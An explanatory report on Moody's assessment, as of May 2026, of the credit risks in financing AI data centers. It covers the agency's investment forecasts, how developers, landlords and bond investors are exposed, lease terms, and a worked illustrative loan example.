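# Moody's assessment of the credit risks in AI data-center financing, as of May 2026

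## What Moody's said, when it said it, and how a data center is financed

Moody's Ratings, one of the three large credit-rating agencies, expects artificial intelligence to draw heavy investment into data centers, possibly more than $2 trillion over four years. It also thinks the sites' large electricity needs and uncertainty about future demand for computing may create long-term credit risks for developers, landlords and investors.

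A data center is a building full of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Most of the demand for new ones comes from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle). Hyperscalers build many of their own sites but also rent a lot of space. A developer secures the land and power and puts up the building, and a landlord owns it once a tenant has moved in. Both borrow heavily. Credit risk is the chance that a borrower fails to pay its lenders in full and on time. Even a full, profitable data center can be a credit risk if its loan runs longer than its leases.

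### A warning from May 2025

The assessment comes from the summary of a 12-minute Moody's podcast episode, *How Data Centers Are Defying Growth Risks*. Louis Hau, a research writer at the agency, hosted it, and his guests were the Moody's analysts John Medina and Ryan Wobbrock. Moody's released the episode on 7 May 2025, so the "next four years" in its $2 trillion figure end in 2029. That figure is out of date, since by January 2026 Moody's was forecasting at least $3 trillion over five years.

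The podcast was part of a larger research campaign that included five reports, which Moody's summarizes on an undated web page, *Data centers*. Their dates come from the reading list in the agency's January outlook, available in Portuguese as *Perspectiva de 2026* (2026). The first report, on 5 May 2025, covered the growing size of new projects and the risk of building too many. The others covered spending on computing equipment (7 May), electric utilities (8 May), real estate investment trusts, the property companies that own many data centers (12 May), and bonds backed by data-center rents and mortgages (13 May). The phrase about developers, landlords and investors also appears in the summary of the 5 May report, where Moody's blamed only uncertain computing needs. The podcast summary added the energy requirement two days later.

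A Moody's judgment from May 2025 came to look like news a year later. On 30 May 2026, *662 Billion Reasons To Worry* (2026), a post on the blog The Last Chance of Freedom, summarized an article from the financial site ZeroHedge. The article's headline combined a Moody's warning about data-center funding with a debt deal that the investment firm Apollo was marketing for the AI company Anthropic. The $662 billion in the headline is the rent that five hyperscalers have promised on leases that have not yet begun. Moody's published that figure on 23 February 2026 in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), using company filings for the end of 2025. The February report is about lease accounting and does not discuss the Anthropic deal.

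No Moody's credit report on data centers dated May 2026 has turned up. The closest match is a media briefing on insurance, reported on 8 May in *Managing and pricing data centre risk remains a key challenge* (Musselwhite, 2026). At the briefing, Brandan Holmes, a senior credit officer at Moody's, described the difficulty of insuring $10 billion to $20 billion of property in one place and repeated the January forecast of at least $3 trillion. By late June, Moody's had also written about the strain on state and local governments, according to Bubny's article for a property-trade site, *Moody's: Data Center Growth Heightens Credit Risks for Governments*.

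So the assessment "as of May 2026" combines a year-old judgment with a three-month-old number. Moody's has not withdrawn it, and the sums have kept growing. *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026), published on 1 December 2026 by the Chinese financial site 金融界, reported that Moody's now expects the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, to spend more than $1 trillion on capital projects in 2027. The five hyperscalers also have about $1 trillion of data-center leases that have not yet begun.

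### What a rating measures

A credit rating is an opinion about one borrower or one debt, on a scale that lets investors compare it with others. Moody's *Rating Symbols and Definitions* (2023) ties the long-term rating to how likely the borrower is to default and how much the lender would lose in a default. For securitized debt, the agency multiplies the two to get an expected loss rate. A loan that has a fair chance of default but is secured by a valuable building can therefore get a higher rating than its chance of default alone would justify, although Moody's may limit how much the collateral can raise the rating.

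Moody's rating scale runs from Aaa down to C. From Aa to Caa, Moody's adds a 1, 2 or 3 to mark the top, middle or bottom of each band, which makes 21 steps. The most important line for lenders is between Baa3, the lowest investment-grade rating, and Ba1, the highest high-yield, or junk, rating. Many insurers and pension funds can hold little or no junk debt. The table compares Moody's bands with those of its rival S&P, following a comparison by the broker Schwab, and adds some companies from the data-center business with their Moody's ratings in January 2026.

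| Moody's | S&P | Credit risk | Data-center companies, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaa | AAA | Lowest | Microsoft |
| Aa | AA | Very low | Alphabet (Aa2), Meta (Aa3) |
| A | A | Low | Amazon (A1) |
| Baa | BBB | Moderate | Oracle (Baa2, negative outlook) |
| Ba | BB | Substantial | WULF Compute (Ba2), CoreWeave (Ba3) |
| B | B | High | |
| Caa, Ca | CCC, CC, C | Very high, or close to default | |
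| C | D | Typically in default | |

The ratings in the last column vary widely for companies in the same business. Microsoft has the highest rating on the scale and CoreWeave's is twelve steps lower, and a landlord might have either company as a tenant.

Moody's says in a notice printed with its research that its ratings do not cover liquidity risk, market value risk or price swings. An investor who has to sell a data-center bond when prices are down can lose money even if the bond has paid every coupon on time. Moody's also adds "sf" to its ratings of securitized debt to warn investors that such a bond may behave differently from a company's bond with the same grade, though the agency aims for the two to perform about equally over long periods.

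Moody's discloses that most issuers of the debt it rates agreed to pay for the rating before Moody's assigned it, so the customer is usually the party that gains from a high grade. But the agency points to its policies on independence, and its page *Credit ratings* describes a commercial staff that deals with clients and a separate analytical staff that does the rating. Investors can also buy ratings by subscription.

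A sector warning like the one Moody's gave in May 2025 is research, in which analysts describe where trouble might come from across an industry. The January outlook and the February lease report both state that they announce no rating action. An agency can therefore warn about data centers in general and, without contradiction, rate a particular data-center loan investment grade if the lease behind it is strong enough.

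### From an empty site to a bond

The money arrives in stages, and different people supply it at each one.

A developer first secures land and a power supply, then looks for a tenant, usually before building much. Moody's reports that large technology companies have leased most new capacity in advance. A signed lease makes the rest of the project possible because lenders will advance far more against rent promised by a company like Microsoft than against a building the developer only hopes to fill. The site normally goes into a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up to own one project or pool of assets and borrow against it. The SPV's lenders rely on the rent and the building for repayment.

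The construction loan comes next. Most development money so far has come from project finance (lending against a single project's future income), corporate bank loans and private capital, with developers, tenants or both putting in equity. Banks still lead at this stage, but institutional investors such as insurers and funds lend more during construction than they used to because the projects have grown so large. A late transformer or a shortage of electricians can hurt a lender at this stage, since tenants usually pay no rent until the building is complete. Some tenants that need capacity quickly now take on some of this risk by agreeing to treat a building as complete even if its power supply is not yet available, which tenants did not usually do before.

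The tenant then takes over the building and starts paying rent. Often one company signs the lease and another uses the computers. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest users of data centers, but lenders prefer to have an established company sign. Moody's expects large technology companies to keep backing most of these leases, directly or indirectly.

Moody's says American data-center leases have historically run for 10 to 15 years, but some are now getting longer and others shorter. Leases are stretching past 15 years where lenders want the rent from the first lease to repay the whole debt. Other hyperscalers sign much shorter leases, closer to the working life of the computers inside, with options to renew. In those deals the tenant often gives a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if it leaves and the building is then worth less than an agreed sum. The two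 arrangements allocate the risk of an empty building differently, so knowing that a project has "a lease with a hyperscaler" isn't enough to tell who bears that risk.

The landlord may be the developer itself or a later buyer. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) lists developers, infrastructure funds, real estate investment trusts and private equity investors as the providers of equity. Many landlords other than the hyperscalers lease out the building with its power and cooling but without the computers, which the credit-research firm Octus calls the "powered shell" in *AI Infrastructure From Zero to 100B and Beyond*. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave instead rent out the chips. WULF Compute, in the table above, is both developer and landlord. Moody's, in *Bringing transparency to large scale AI data center financing*, describes it as a single-purpose company that is turning a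 former industrial site in New York into data centers, on long leases to AI-focused tenants. Moody's rated it Ba2, two notches below investment grade, after weighing how dependable those leases were.

Once the building is finished and earning rent, the owner replaces the construction loan with longer-term debt, and the banks can lend the repaid money to the next project. Insurance Journal (2026) reported Moody's view that the build-out will have to draw on many parts of the credit market. At this stage, the owner can sell a bond directly to investors, borrow from investment funds and insurers (private credit), or use securitization, in which investors buy bonds repaid from the rents or loans of a pool of assets. Commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) are repaid from mortgages on buildings, sometimes from one mortgage on one very large property. Data-center asset-backed securities (ABS)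 are repaid from the lease income of a group of data centers.

Securitization has grown quickly. By Moody's count, American CMBS deals backed by a single data-center property or a single borrower totaled about $11 billion in 2025, up from $3 billion in 2024, and data-center ABS added about $15 billion. Both are small compared with the trillions in the forecasts. Moody's expects them to grow again in 2026, partly to replace construction loans and partly to replace ABS notes that are coming due. A landlord may therefore have to refinance a building more than once, each time on terms that depend on the tenant, the rent and market conditions.

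On its campaign page, Moody's names execution, renewal and refinancing as the risks to developers, landlords and investors. Execution risk arises during the construction loan, when cost overruns or delays can make a project fail even if it has a good tenant. Renewal risk is the chance that the tenant leaves, or stays at a lower rent, while the owner still owes money. Refinancing risk is the chance that the owner cannot replace a loan on affordable terms when it falls due. An owner who pays off the whole debt from the first lease avoids most of the renewal and refinancing risk. Construction Dive quotes Moody's as saying that "an increasing number of new financings" now work this way, which is also why long-term investors, who seldom accept renewal risk, have become willing to lend.

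### An example project

The calculations below are for a hypothetical data center and make the later arguments easier to weigh. The main figures come from published estimates.

The example data center has 100 megawatts (MW) of capacity and costs $1.4 billion to build, including power equipment but not computers. That cost is based on figures from Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, who puts a 200 MW AI campus at $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for power and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Building and power make up about a third of the total, and half of that third is roughly $1.4 billion. (Adding his two separate items and halving the sum gives $1.3 billion; the difference is due to rounding.) *Financing the Data Center Boom*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, gives $8 million to $14 million per MW for the shell alone, so the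 example is at the top of that range. The tenant buys the computers, which would cost another $2.8 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices.

The rent is $150 per kilowatt per month. Large leases in northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, went for $130 to $190 in 2025, according to figures Moody's took from the research firm datacenterHawk. A hundred megawatts is 100,000 kilowatts, so the tenant pays $15 million a month, or $180 million a year. The example assumes the tenant also pays the operating costs, including electricity, and that the whole $180 million is available for debt payments.

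The owner borrows $1.1 billion at 7% and repays it in equal yearly payments over 15 years. The standard formula for such a loan is

yearly payment = loan × rate ÷ (1 − (1 + rate)^−years)

which here gives $1.1 billion × 0.07 ÷ (1 − 1.07^−15), or about $121 million. Debt service coverage is the yearly income available for debt divided by the yearly interest and repayment: 180 ÷ 121, or about 1.5.

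| Example project (illustrative) | |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 100 MW |
| Building and power, without computers | $1.4 billion |
| Owner's equity | $0.3 billion |
| Debt | $1.1 billion at 7% over 15 years |
| Rent | $150 per kW per month, $180 million a year |
| Yearly debt payment | $121 million |
| Debt service coverage | about 1.5 |
| Still owed after 5 years | $848 million |
| Still owed after 10 years | $495 million |

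Coverage of 1.5 means that rent could fall by a third, to about $101 per kilowatt, and still cover the loan payment. While the lease holds, the owner keeps about $59 million a year on $300 million of equity, before tax and its own overheads. This high return explains why so many people want to own data centers. The debt shrinks slowly at first because $77 million of the first year's payment is interest and only $44 million reduces the loan. After ten years, the length of many older leases, the owner still owes 45% of what it borrowed.

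The 7% rate and the 15-year term are debatable assumptions. Rents vary, and coverage would be 1.3 at $130 per kilowatt and 1.9 at $190. The example holds rent flat, but Moody's notes that data-center rents typically rise by 2% to 3.5% a year, which would improve coverage over time. The loan is fairly large, at 79% of the cost. Van Nieuwerburgh's *Data Centers* (2026) puts debt on data-center real estate closer to 70%. At 70%, the owner would borrow $980 million and coverage would be nearly 1.7.

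For simplicity, Van Nieuwerburgh's example charges rent on all 200 MW of the campus's power, which makes the project look stronger. Only about 167 MW reaches the computers, because cooling and other equipment use the rest. A landlord paid only for that 167 MW would collect about $150 million a year, and coverage would drop to roughly 1.2.

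## Moody's view: strong demand now, credit risk later

Moody's was already making this argument almost ten months before the podcast of May 2025. *Huge demand for data centers right now masks underlying credit risks* (2024), an episode of another Moody's podcast from 17 July 2024, forecast that investment in new capacity would exceed $2 trillion worldwide over five years. It added that customers' real demand and better technology could limit the long-term need for that capacity. Moody's has since raised its forecast and kept nearly the same caveat. In the 2024 episode, John Medina, also a guest in 2025, explained the implications for holders of company debt, bank loans, securitizations and private credit.

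### What the trillions cover

Between July 2024 and January 2026, Moody's published four totals that measure different things over different periods. Dividing each total by the number of years it covers makes them easier to compare.

| Forecast | Total | Period | What it covers | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | over $2 trillion | five years, through 2028 | The whole supply chain, including chips, telecoms and power | over $400 billion |
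| January 2025 | about $2.5 trillion | through 2028 | What it would take to meet demand if nothing held building back | $500 billion to $625 billion |
| May 2025 | possibly over $2 trillion | four years | Data centers, with no breakdown | over $500 billion |
| January 2026 | at least $3 trillion | 2026 to 2030 | Computing equipment, buildings and new power plants, but no transmission lines | at least $600 billion |

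A Moody's infographic, *Data centers will require more than $2 trillion*, is the source for what the 2024 figure covers. According to Dux (2025), in *Moody's: global data centre demand will surge in 2025*, the next figure appeared in the agency's outlook for 2025. Its yearly average is a range because the total may or may not include 2024. On these averages, expected spending rose by about half in eighteen months. The apparent drop from $2.5 trillion to $2 trillion in early 2025 may only be because the larger figure did not account for obstacles such as power shortages.

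The January 2026 total depends on some large assumptions. Moody's supposed that new gas-fired plants would meet half of the extra need for electricity. It also applied American building costs to the whole world, and it concedes that this may make the total too high, because the Asia-Pacific region builds more cheaply and accounts for half of the growth in demand. The error could be big. Half of $3 trillion is $1.5 trillion, whereas the same outlook puts Asia-Pacific's bill at up to $900 billion over five years. (The comparison is rough, since the regional estimate may leave out power plants.)

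Asia-Pacific also helps explain why the totals keep rising. In 2024, TechNode Global reported a Moody's forecast of $564 billion for the region through 2028, starting from about 10,500 MW of capacity. The 2026 estimate is 60% higher and starts from about 16,000 MW, or 50% more capacity. Moody's expected capacity to grow roughly 20% a year in both cases. If the two counts include the same kinds of site, most of the increase comes from the larger starting point rather than faster expected growth.

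The $3 trillion estimate now looks low and is best read as a minimum. In January, Moody's expected the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave to invest $500 billion in 2026 and $600 billion in 2027. By December, it expected $800 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027, according to 金融界. Those two years alone would come to 60% of the five-year total, although some of the money will go to things other than data centers. Moody's has not rushed to revise the total. *Sustainable debt finds a niche in data centers* (Venkataraman, 2026), a July article by one of its managers, still used "at least $3 trillion".

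None of these totals measures debt. Technology companies pay for much of the build-out from their own earnings, and tenants usually buy the computers. If buildings and power make up about a third of the cost, as Van Nieuwerburgh estimates, they account for about $1 trillion of the $3 trillion. Hyperscalers will pay for a good part of that themselves. Developers, landlords and their lenders are exposed to the rest, which is still a very large sum to lend against one kind of building.

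### Why a full building can become a bad loan

The market currently favors data-center landlords. Moody's thinks that early leasing by hyperscalers limits the risk of empty buildings but increases dependence on a few tenants. In northern Virginia, rents for large leases rose by $20 to $40 per kilowatt per month between 2024 and 2025. Average rents in Atlanta rose by almost 39% between 2023 and 2025. Part of the increase comes from landlords passing on higher construction costs, so rents are an imperfect measure of scarcity. But Moody's does not expect supply and demand to balance for several years in most markets. It worries more about China, where overbuilding and fast-changing technology could leave capacity underused.

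Moody's addressed the period after that in its report of 5 May 2025. According to Connect CRE's *Data Center Scale-Up Continues* (2025), Moody's thought global capacity might grow by 20% or more a year late in the decade. Moody's also said that growth would eventually level off, but that "identifying that inflection point has become increasingly difficult" because AI campuses had joined cloud computing as a source of demand.

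This prediction is hard to fault but not very useful, because every boom slows eventually and a lender can't price in a date that nobody knows. The warning is useful only when combined with a repayment schedule. Medina told Bloomberg in January 2026, in an article carried by Insurance Journal, that capacity "will be needed at some point in the next 10 years or so". That may well be right, but if the example project's building stood empty for two of those years, its owner would still owe $121 million in each.

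Moody's understands that tenants typically replace servers used for the most advanced work, such as training large language models, every four years, so a 15-year loan spans almost four generations of machines. Newer chips might do the same work in less space, or they might need more power and a different kind of cooling than the building can supply. In the second case, the landlord could lose the tenant even if demand for computing keeps growing.

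The best location for a data center could also change. Many new campuses are in remote places with cheap power, which suits training AI models because training can happen almost anywhere. Inference, which means answering users' requests, has so far worked better near large populations, where the delay is shorter. In its January outlook, Moody's says that cheap power may not be enough to keep tenants at some remote sites, but also that new technology could make distance matter less and so raise the value of those sites. Both could happen at different times, and the order would matter to lenders.

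The shortage of electricity also makes new data centers slower and more expensive to build. A grid connection often takes longer to get than the data center takes to build, and a developer that installs its own power plant usually has to buy spare capacity to cover breakdowns and maintenance. But the shortage protects owners whose data centers already have power, because competitors can't easily open nearby. If it eased, new developments would become less risky, while existing ones would lose some of their advantage.

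By December 2026 the slowdown had not arrived. 金融界 reported that Moody's expected demand for AI computing to hold up in 2027, with shortages of chips and power making construction slower and more expensive. That demand would help owners fill their data centers in 2027, but the forecast is of little use in judging the risk Moody's had described, since a 15-year lease signed in 2025 runs until 2040.

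### Developers: getting the building finished

Developers borrow to build data centers before they collect rent. Dux reported in January 2025 that Moody's expected borrowing to rise relative to income at developers of hyperscale sites due between 2026 and 2028, and to stay high while they built at a faster pace. Transformers and backup generators take a long time to arrive, and a utility worried about its grid's reliability may stop making new connections with little warning.

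Once the owner of the example project has drawn the whole $1.1 billion loan, each month of delay costs about $6.4 million in interest and $15 million in rent that a tenant would have paid. Developers try to avoid delays by ordering equipment early and running two shifts of builders, but Moody's still expects that many sites on fast schedules could open late.

Leases often give tenants strong rights against a developer that misses its delivery date, but tenants are currently so short of computing capacity that they usually take the building whenever it is ready. Some also share the cost of unexpected events and the risk of late power. Moody's warns that this could change once the market is better balanced. Developers would then have less protection just when they need it most, because tenants could go elsewhere.

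Developers also make concessions to win a hyperscaler's business. The 2025 outlook described shorter initial leases, with short extensions at the tenant's option. A developer may accept such terms on one project in the hope of winning more projects from the same tenant, but its lenders are then relying on a relationship that isn't in the contract.

Some of the new developers have little experience of running data centers, and Moody's expects more operating problems as their numbers grow. The new developers include bitcoin miners, whose large existing grid connections can save a hyperscaler years of waiting. But miners' sites are generally in less important markets, and the buildings may be harder to rent a second time. Besides WULF Compute, the January outlook names Cipher Compute, a subsidiary of the miner Cipher Mining, and Flash Compute, a joint venture between the miner TeraWulf and the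 AI cloud company Fluidstack. Moody's rated both Ba3, one step below WULF Compute.

### Landlords: keeping it full and up to date

Moody's is fairly calm about the two big real estate investment trusts it rates in this business, Digital Realty and Equinix. Ranjini Venkatesan, the Moody's analyst who covers them, told the trade association Nareit that their yearly investment had averaged 5.5% of gross assets over three years, "which is high". Both had raised money at reasonable prices and found tenants for what they built. Persall (2024), in *Tenant demand for data center REITs to remain robust*, summarized a July 2024 report in which Moody's gave similar reasons for confidence: the trusts share project costs with partners, lease space during construction and earn good returns on it.

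The May 2025 report on the trusts was more cautious. Moody's wrote that a decade of rising demand had left landlords facing more supply and technology changing fast enough to make existing and even planned buildings obsolete. It still expected the trusts to cope if vacancies rose and rents fell, because they had grown at a measured pace and owned many different properties, some in places where it is hard to build more.

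A hyperscaler's strong credit gives limited protection to a special-purpose vehicle with one campus and no other tenants. If the hyperscaler leaves, the vehicle has no other rental income, whereas a trust with hundreds of tenants can lose one and keep operating.

The yearly increases in existing leases are much smaller than the recent rises in rents on new ones. Moody's therefore expects that a tenant in a building that opened between 2025 and 2027 will find it cheaper to renew than to move to a newer one, which gives landlords some protection. If construction costs fell or a glut pushed rents down, renewing would become the more expensive option. Shorter leases make tenants face that choice sooner, and GlobeSt (2026) reported in February that Moody's saw them as a growing risk for landlords.

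Upgrades are a separate problem, and the main reason Moody's singled out turnkey sites in its report on securitizations. At a turnkey site, the landlord supplies the electrical and cooling equipment and the tenant only has to bring its computers. In a barer building, the tenant installs much of that equipment and replaces it when it wears out or becomes outdated. A turnkey landlord earns more rent but has more to lose when the technology changes, because it has to pay for new equipment or lose tenants to sites that have it. Leaving also costs the tenant less, because it has spent less of its own money on the building.

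The owner of the example project has about $59 million a year left after paying the lenders. Suppose the chips of the mid-2030s needed a new cooling system costing $200 million, or $2 million per megawatt (an invented figure). The upgrade would use up more than three years of the owner's surplus, and the higher rent that might pay for it would come only if the tenant agreed to stay.

### Investors: getting the money back

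Lenders face refinancing risk even if the owner has made every payment so far, and after a default, selling the building may not cover the debt.

In May 2025, Moody's counted more than $9 billion of data-center securitizations "through the end of April 2025", with $4.6 billion in commercial mortgage-backed securities and $4.7 billion in asset-backed securities. This count must cover only the first four months of the year, because the whole market was far larger. A speaker in *PFI Data Centre Roundtables 2025*, a discussion published by the financial magazine IFR, put outstanding data-center securitizations at roughly $50 billion. The count is also a little over a third of the approximately $26 billion that Moody's later reported for all of 2025, which fits a four-month total. Moody's warned that these bonds would suffer if tenant demand faltered, and that even fully let sites might produce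 less cash for bondholders as landlords spent more on aging buildings.

Jian Hu, who spoke for Moody's in the IFR discussion, said that commercial mortgage-backed securities have more refinancing risk than asset-backed securities and more "event risk", the chance that a single mishap does serious damage. Asset-backed securities spread the risk over more sites, pay down some of the debt along the way, and often contain triggers that protect investors if income falls. To rate them, Moody's sorts data centers into five tiers and assumes steadier income from the best ones over 10 to 15 years. The tier depends on location, access to power, the quality of the tenant, the length of the lease and the experience of the manager.

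Brian O'Hara, who invests in commercial mortgage-backed securities at the fund manager Janus Henderson, described the usual loan behind them: two years at a floating interest rate, three possible one-year extensions, and no repayment of principal until the end. If the example project had such a loan at a steady 7%, its owner would pay $77 million of interest a year and debt service coverage would be 2.3, which looks much safer than the 1.5 in the original example. But a high coverage ratio can simply mean that repayment of principal has been postponed. After five years the owner would still owe the full $1.1 billion, compared with $848 million on the loan that pays down principal each year.

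Hu and O'Hara agreed that loans due soon should be easy to refinance. Many older leases are far below current rents (O'Hara's figure was 40%), so a new lender can expect the income to rise. Hu thought refinancing would be less certain in five to seven years (about 2030 to 2032), when more debt matures. Some of the shorter leases will also end then.

Recovery after a default is much less tested. In a typical mortgage securitization, the owner can hand over the building and walk away, and a specialist firm then takes charge of it for the bondholders. O'Hara wondered whether a receiver would know how to keep a data center running, especially one with many small tenants. If a data center loses its tenant, the most likely reason is excess capacity, and its lenders would then be selling the building at the same time as other lenders were selling theirs. The chance of default and the size of the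 loss would therefore rise together.

### Why Moody's still gives investment-grade ratings

A bond's rating depends on the contracts behind it. If those contracts last long enough, the later market for data-center space hardly matters to the lenders.

In the example project, a hyperscaler's rent over a 15-year lease repays all the debt, so only the landlord bears the risk that no one wants the building afterward. Under a ten-year lease, the project still owes $495 million when the lease ends, and the lenders need someone to keep paying rent. According to Moody's, full repayment within the first lease can also open a project to investment from infrastructure funds that concentrate on investment-grade debt.

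A long lease isn't enough for an investment-grade rating. Moody's rates all three bitcoin-mining subsidiaries in the Ba band, although it sees helpful features in how such financings work. In a 2026 webinar, *Credit trends in recent US data center and GPU financings*, its analysts discussed what separates investment-grade deals from high-yield ones. They covered the developer's experience, cash reserves and ability to absorb a setback, among other topics, including whether insurance is adequate and whether a lease can be transferred to a new party.

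Most of the protections that Moody's describes leave the risk in existence and move it to someone else.

| Arrangement | Who would otherwise bear the risk | Who takes it on |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant accepts the building before it has power | Developer | Tenant |
| First lease is long enough to repay the debt | Landlord and lenders | Tenant, which commits to pay for longer |
| Short lease with a residual value guarantee | Landlord and lenders | Tenant, up to the agreed sum |
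| Minimum payments for electricity | Utility and its other customers | The data center, and usually its tenant |
| Bonds replace a bank's construction loan | Bank | Bond investors |

The electricity payments are a fairly recent addition. Dux described an Ohio settlement that requires new large data centers to pay for at least 85% of their monthly energy needs even if they use less, which gives them a fixed minimum bill. Regulators had approved the settlement by July 2025, and Moody's called the approval good for the credit of the utility's parent company.

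Four of the five arrangements depend on the tenant's credit. In its outlook, Moody's praises early leasing but lists concentration among a few large companies as a risk. It also considers OpenAI's growing presence a rising credit risk that depends on whether the start-up succeeds, even though Microsoft and, increasingly, Oracle back most of the leases for OpenAI's sites.

Bloomberg's *AI ‘Contagion Channels’ Show Huge Economic Risk If Bubble Bursts* (2026) reported in January that Moody's analysts had also examined a scenario in which a sudden loss of confidence cut the value of AI-related companies by 40%, with severe effects on credit markets and the American economy. The analysts did not say that a bubble existed. Tenants would enter such a slump with very different credit ratings. In January, Oracle, unlike Microsoft, was only two downgrades from junk.

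## The lenders' view: long leases to strong tenants cover the debt

Private investment firms that own and finance data centers argue that a lender does not need to predict demand for computing in 2040 if a tenant with strong credit has already promised to pay rent until the debt is repaid.

Reuters reported the positions of three of these firms, and EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026) summarized them on 30 October. Blue Owl, which has more than 130 data centers open or under construction, says its leases generally run for 15 to 20 years with yearly rent increases. Blackstone says the first leases on most of its portfolio also run for 15 to 20 years, and that 96% of its counterparties are investment grade. Ares leases each facility in advance to an investment-grade hyperscaler for 12 to 15 years, with inflation-linked rent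 and no right to terminate.

These are strong terms, though the firms are describing their own portfolios and have an interest in reassuring investors. Portfolio averages are also of limited use to a lender with a claim on one building. Blackstone put its counterparties' average market value at $2.5 trillion, but a landlord can collect rent from a parent company only if the parent signed the lease or guaranteed it.

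### How each term protects a lender

Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by a law firm that advises on these deals, lists the length of the first lease among the terms that matter most to a bond's rating, because rating agencies give little or no credit for renewals that the tenant can refuse.

In the example project, a 15-year lease matches the 15-year loan. If the lease ran for only 12 years, the shortest term Ares describes, the owner would still owe $317 million when it ended. The lender could require full repayment within those 12 years, before the tenant could leave, but yearly payments would rise from $121 million to $138 million and debt service coverage would fall from 1.5 to 1.3. A 20-year lease would provide another $900 million in rent over the five years after the loan was due, in case the loan needed extending.

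The tenant also has to pay whether or not it uses the space. If it could cancel after five years, the lender in the example would still be owed $848 million against an empty building. Clifford Chance calls a right to cancel for convenience "a non-starter" for a rating and says any termination option should come with a fee large enough to cover the remaining debt.

Even a tenant that stays may pay less, because some leases reduce the rent when the landlord's service falls short. Clifford Chance recommends capping these reductions or putting the service promises in a separate contract. It also favors the triple-net lease, under which the tenant pays taxes, insurance and maintenance. In the example project, the tenant pays these costs. If the landlord paid them instead, at $40 million a year (an invented figure), coverage would drop from 1.5 to about 1.2.

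According to Clifford Chance, the tenant's credit and the guarantee behind the rent limit how high the bond can be rated, and the other lease terms only help it reach that limit. The lease should therefore prevent the tenant from transferring its obligations to a weaker company. Otherwise, a lender that approved a loan based on Microsoft's credit could end up relying on a start-up's.

Signing a tenant before construction removes the risk of finishing a building without one, but the building may still be late. Lenders therefore like leases under which rent starts on a fixed date, even if construction overruns. Without a fixed date, interest during a one-year delay would use up about a quarter of the equity in the example project.

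### An investment-grade deal and a high-yield one

Whether a bond is investment grade depends largely on how directly a strong company backs it. In the safest deals that Clifford Chance describes, an investment-grade hyperscaler leases the campus directly until the bond matures, and the bond's rating follows the hyperscaler's. In high-yield deals, the tenant is unrated, or the hyperscaler's support is capped, is missing or begins only when rent payments start. Bondholders then bear the construction risk.

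In May 2026, the rating agency KBRA (2026) rated $14 billion of notes BBB. The notes are for a 974 MW campus in Michigan that Blackstone and the developer Related Digital are sponsoring. The New York data-center owner WULF Compute, a useful high-yield comparison, sold $3.2 billion of bonds in October 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *As AI Companies Borrow Billions, Debt Investors Grow Wary*.

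| | Michigan campus | WULF Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | BBB (KBRA), for the notes | Ba2 (Moody's), for the company |
| Tenant | An Oracle subsidiary, guaranteed by Oracle | Fluidstack is the largest, with support from Google |
| Completion guarantee | A limited one from Related Digital's parent | None mentioned in Moody's case study |
| Start of rent | Fixed dates | Not stated in the case study |
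| Repayment | In full, without relying on lease renewals | Some repayment is mandatory |

The Michigan notes have a small cushion. KBRA expects coverage to average 1.14, so if rent fell by little more than 12%, it would no longer cover the debt payments. If the example project's lenders accepted the same coverage, its $180 million of rent would support a loan of about $1.44 billion, which is more than the building costs. Lenders accept such a small margin because they trust the lease, so an investment-grade project may have less cash to spare than a junk-rated one if its tenant stops paying. KBRA says it could downgrade the notes if Oracle's credit, which was already close to junk in January, weakens.

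High-yield deals compensate for weaker support partly by controlling where the cash goes. Moody's lists a lockbox among WULF Compute's protections for lenders, along with a reserve account for debt payments and limits on further borrowing. The law firm White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom* (2026) explains that in a lockbox, the tenant pays its rent into an account controlled by a trustee, which sets aside the money for debt before the developer gets any.

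Many high-yield issuers must also use half of their surplus cash to offer to buy back bonds before they pay dividends. Suppose the example project had a 7% bond with this rule and no fixed repayments. If investors accepted every offer, the project would owe about $824 million after five years, slightly less than the $848 million on its ordinary loan. But the buybacks shrink when rent falls, and the project could miss them without defaulting. Missing a fixed repayment would give lenders the right to step in.

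A hyperscaler's support can be valuable even when another company is the tenant. Meridian, a joint venture between Fluidstack and an investment affiliate of Coatue Management, raised $5.7 billion in April 2026 for two data centers in Indiana. Google agreed to cover the contracted rent if Fluidstack failed to pay, and White & Case reports that investors offered to buy more than three times the amount of bonds available.

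However, investors may accept a slightly lower interest rate when a hyperscaler leases the data center directly. Clifford Chance compared two investment-grade bonds from the same sponsor, sold about six weeks apart. Beacon Point in Texas, which has a hyperscaler as its tenant, borrowed at a rate about 0.2 percentage points lower than River Bend in Louisiana, where a hyperscaler guaranteed an unrated tenant. That difference would save $2.2 million a year on the example's loan. Clifford Chance acknowledges that it could also reflect timing and construction protections.

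### Moody's on late buildings and loans due in 2027–29

In research on private credit dated 27 October 2026, Moody's raised two problems for the lenders' case. EconoTimes reported that Moody's warned that delays in construction, power supply, final testing or the tenant's own preparations can postpone revenue and make a loan harder to refinance. Even a finished building may lack power or paying users, so Moody's wants analysts to check whether the building is operating and generating cash.

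Oracle must start paying rent on a fixed date and cannot cancel its lease if a building is late, which protects the Michigan noteholders from much of the risk of construction delays. Projects whose rent starts only on completion are more exposed. Their construction lenders expect a long-term lender to repay them, and long-term lenders are unlikely to lend against a building with no income.

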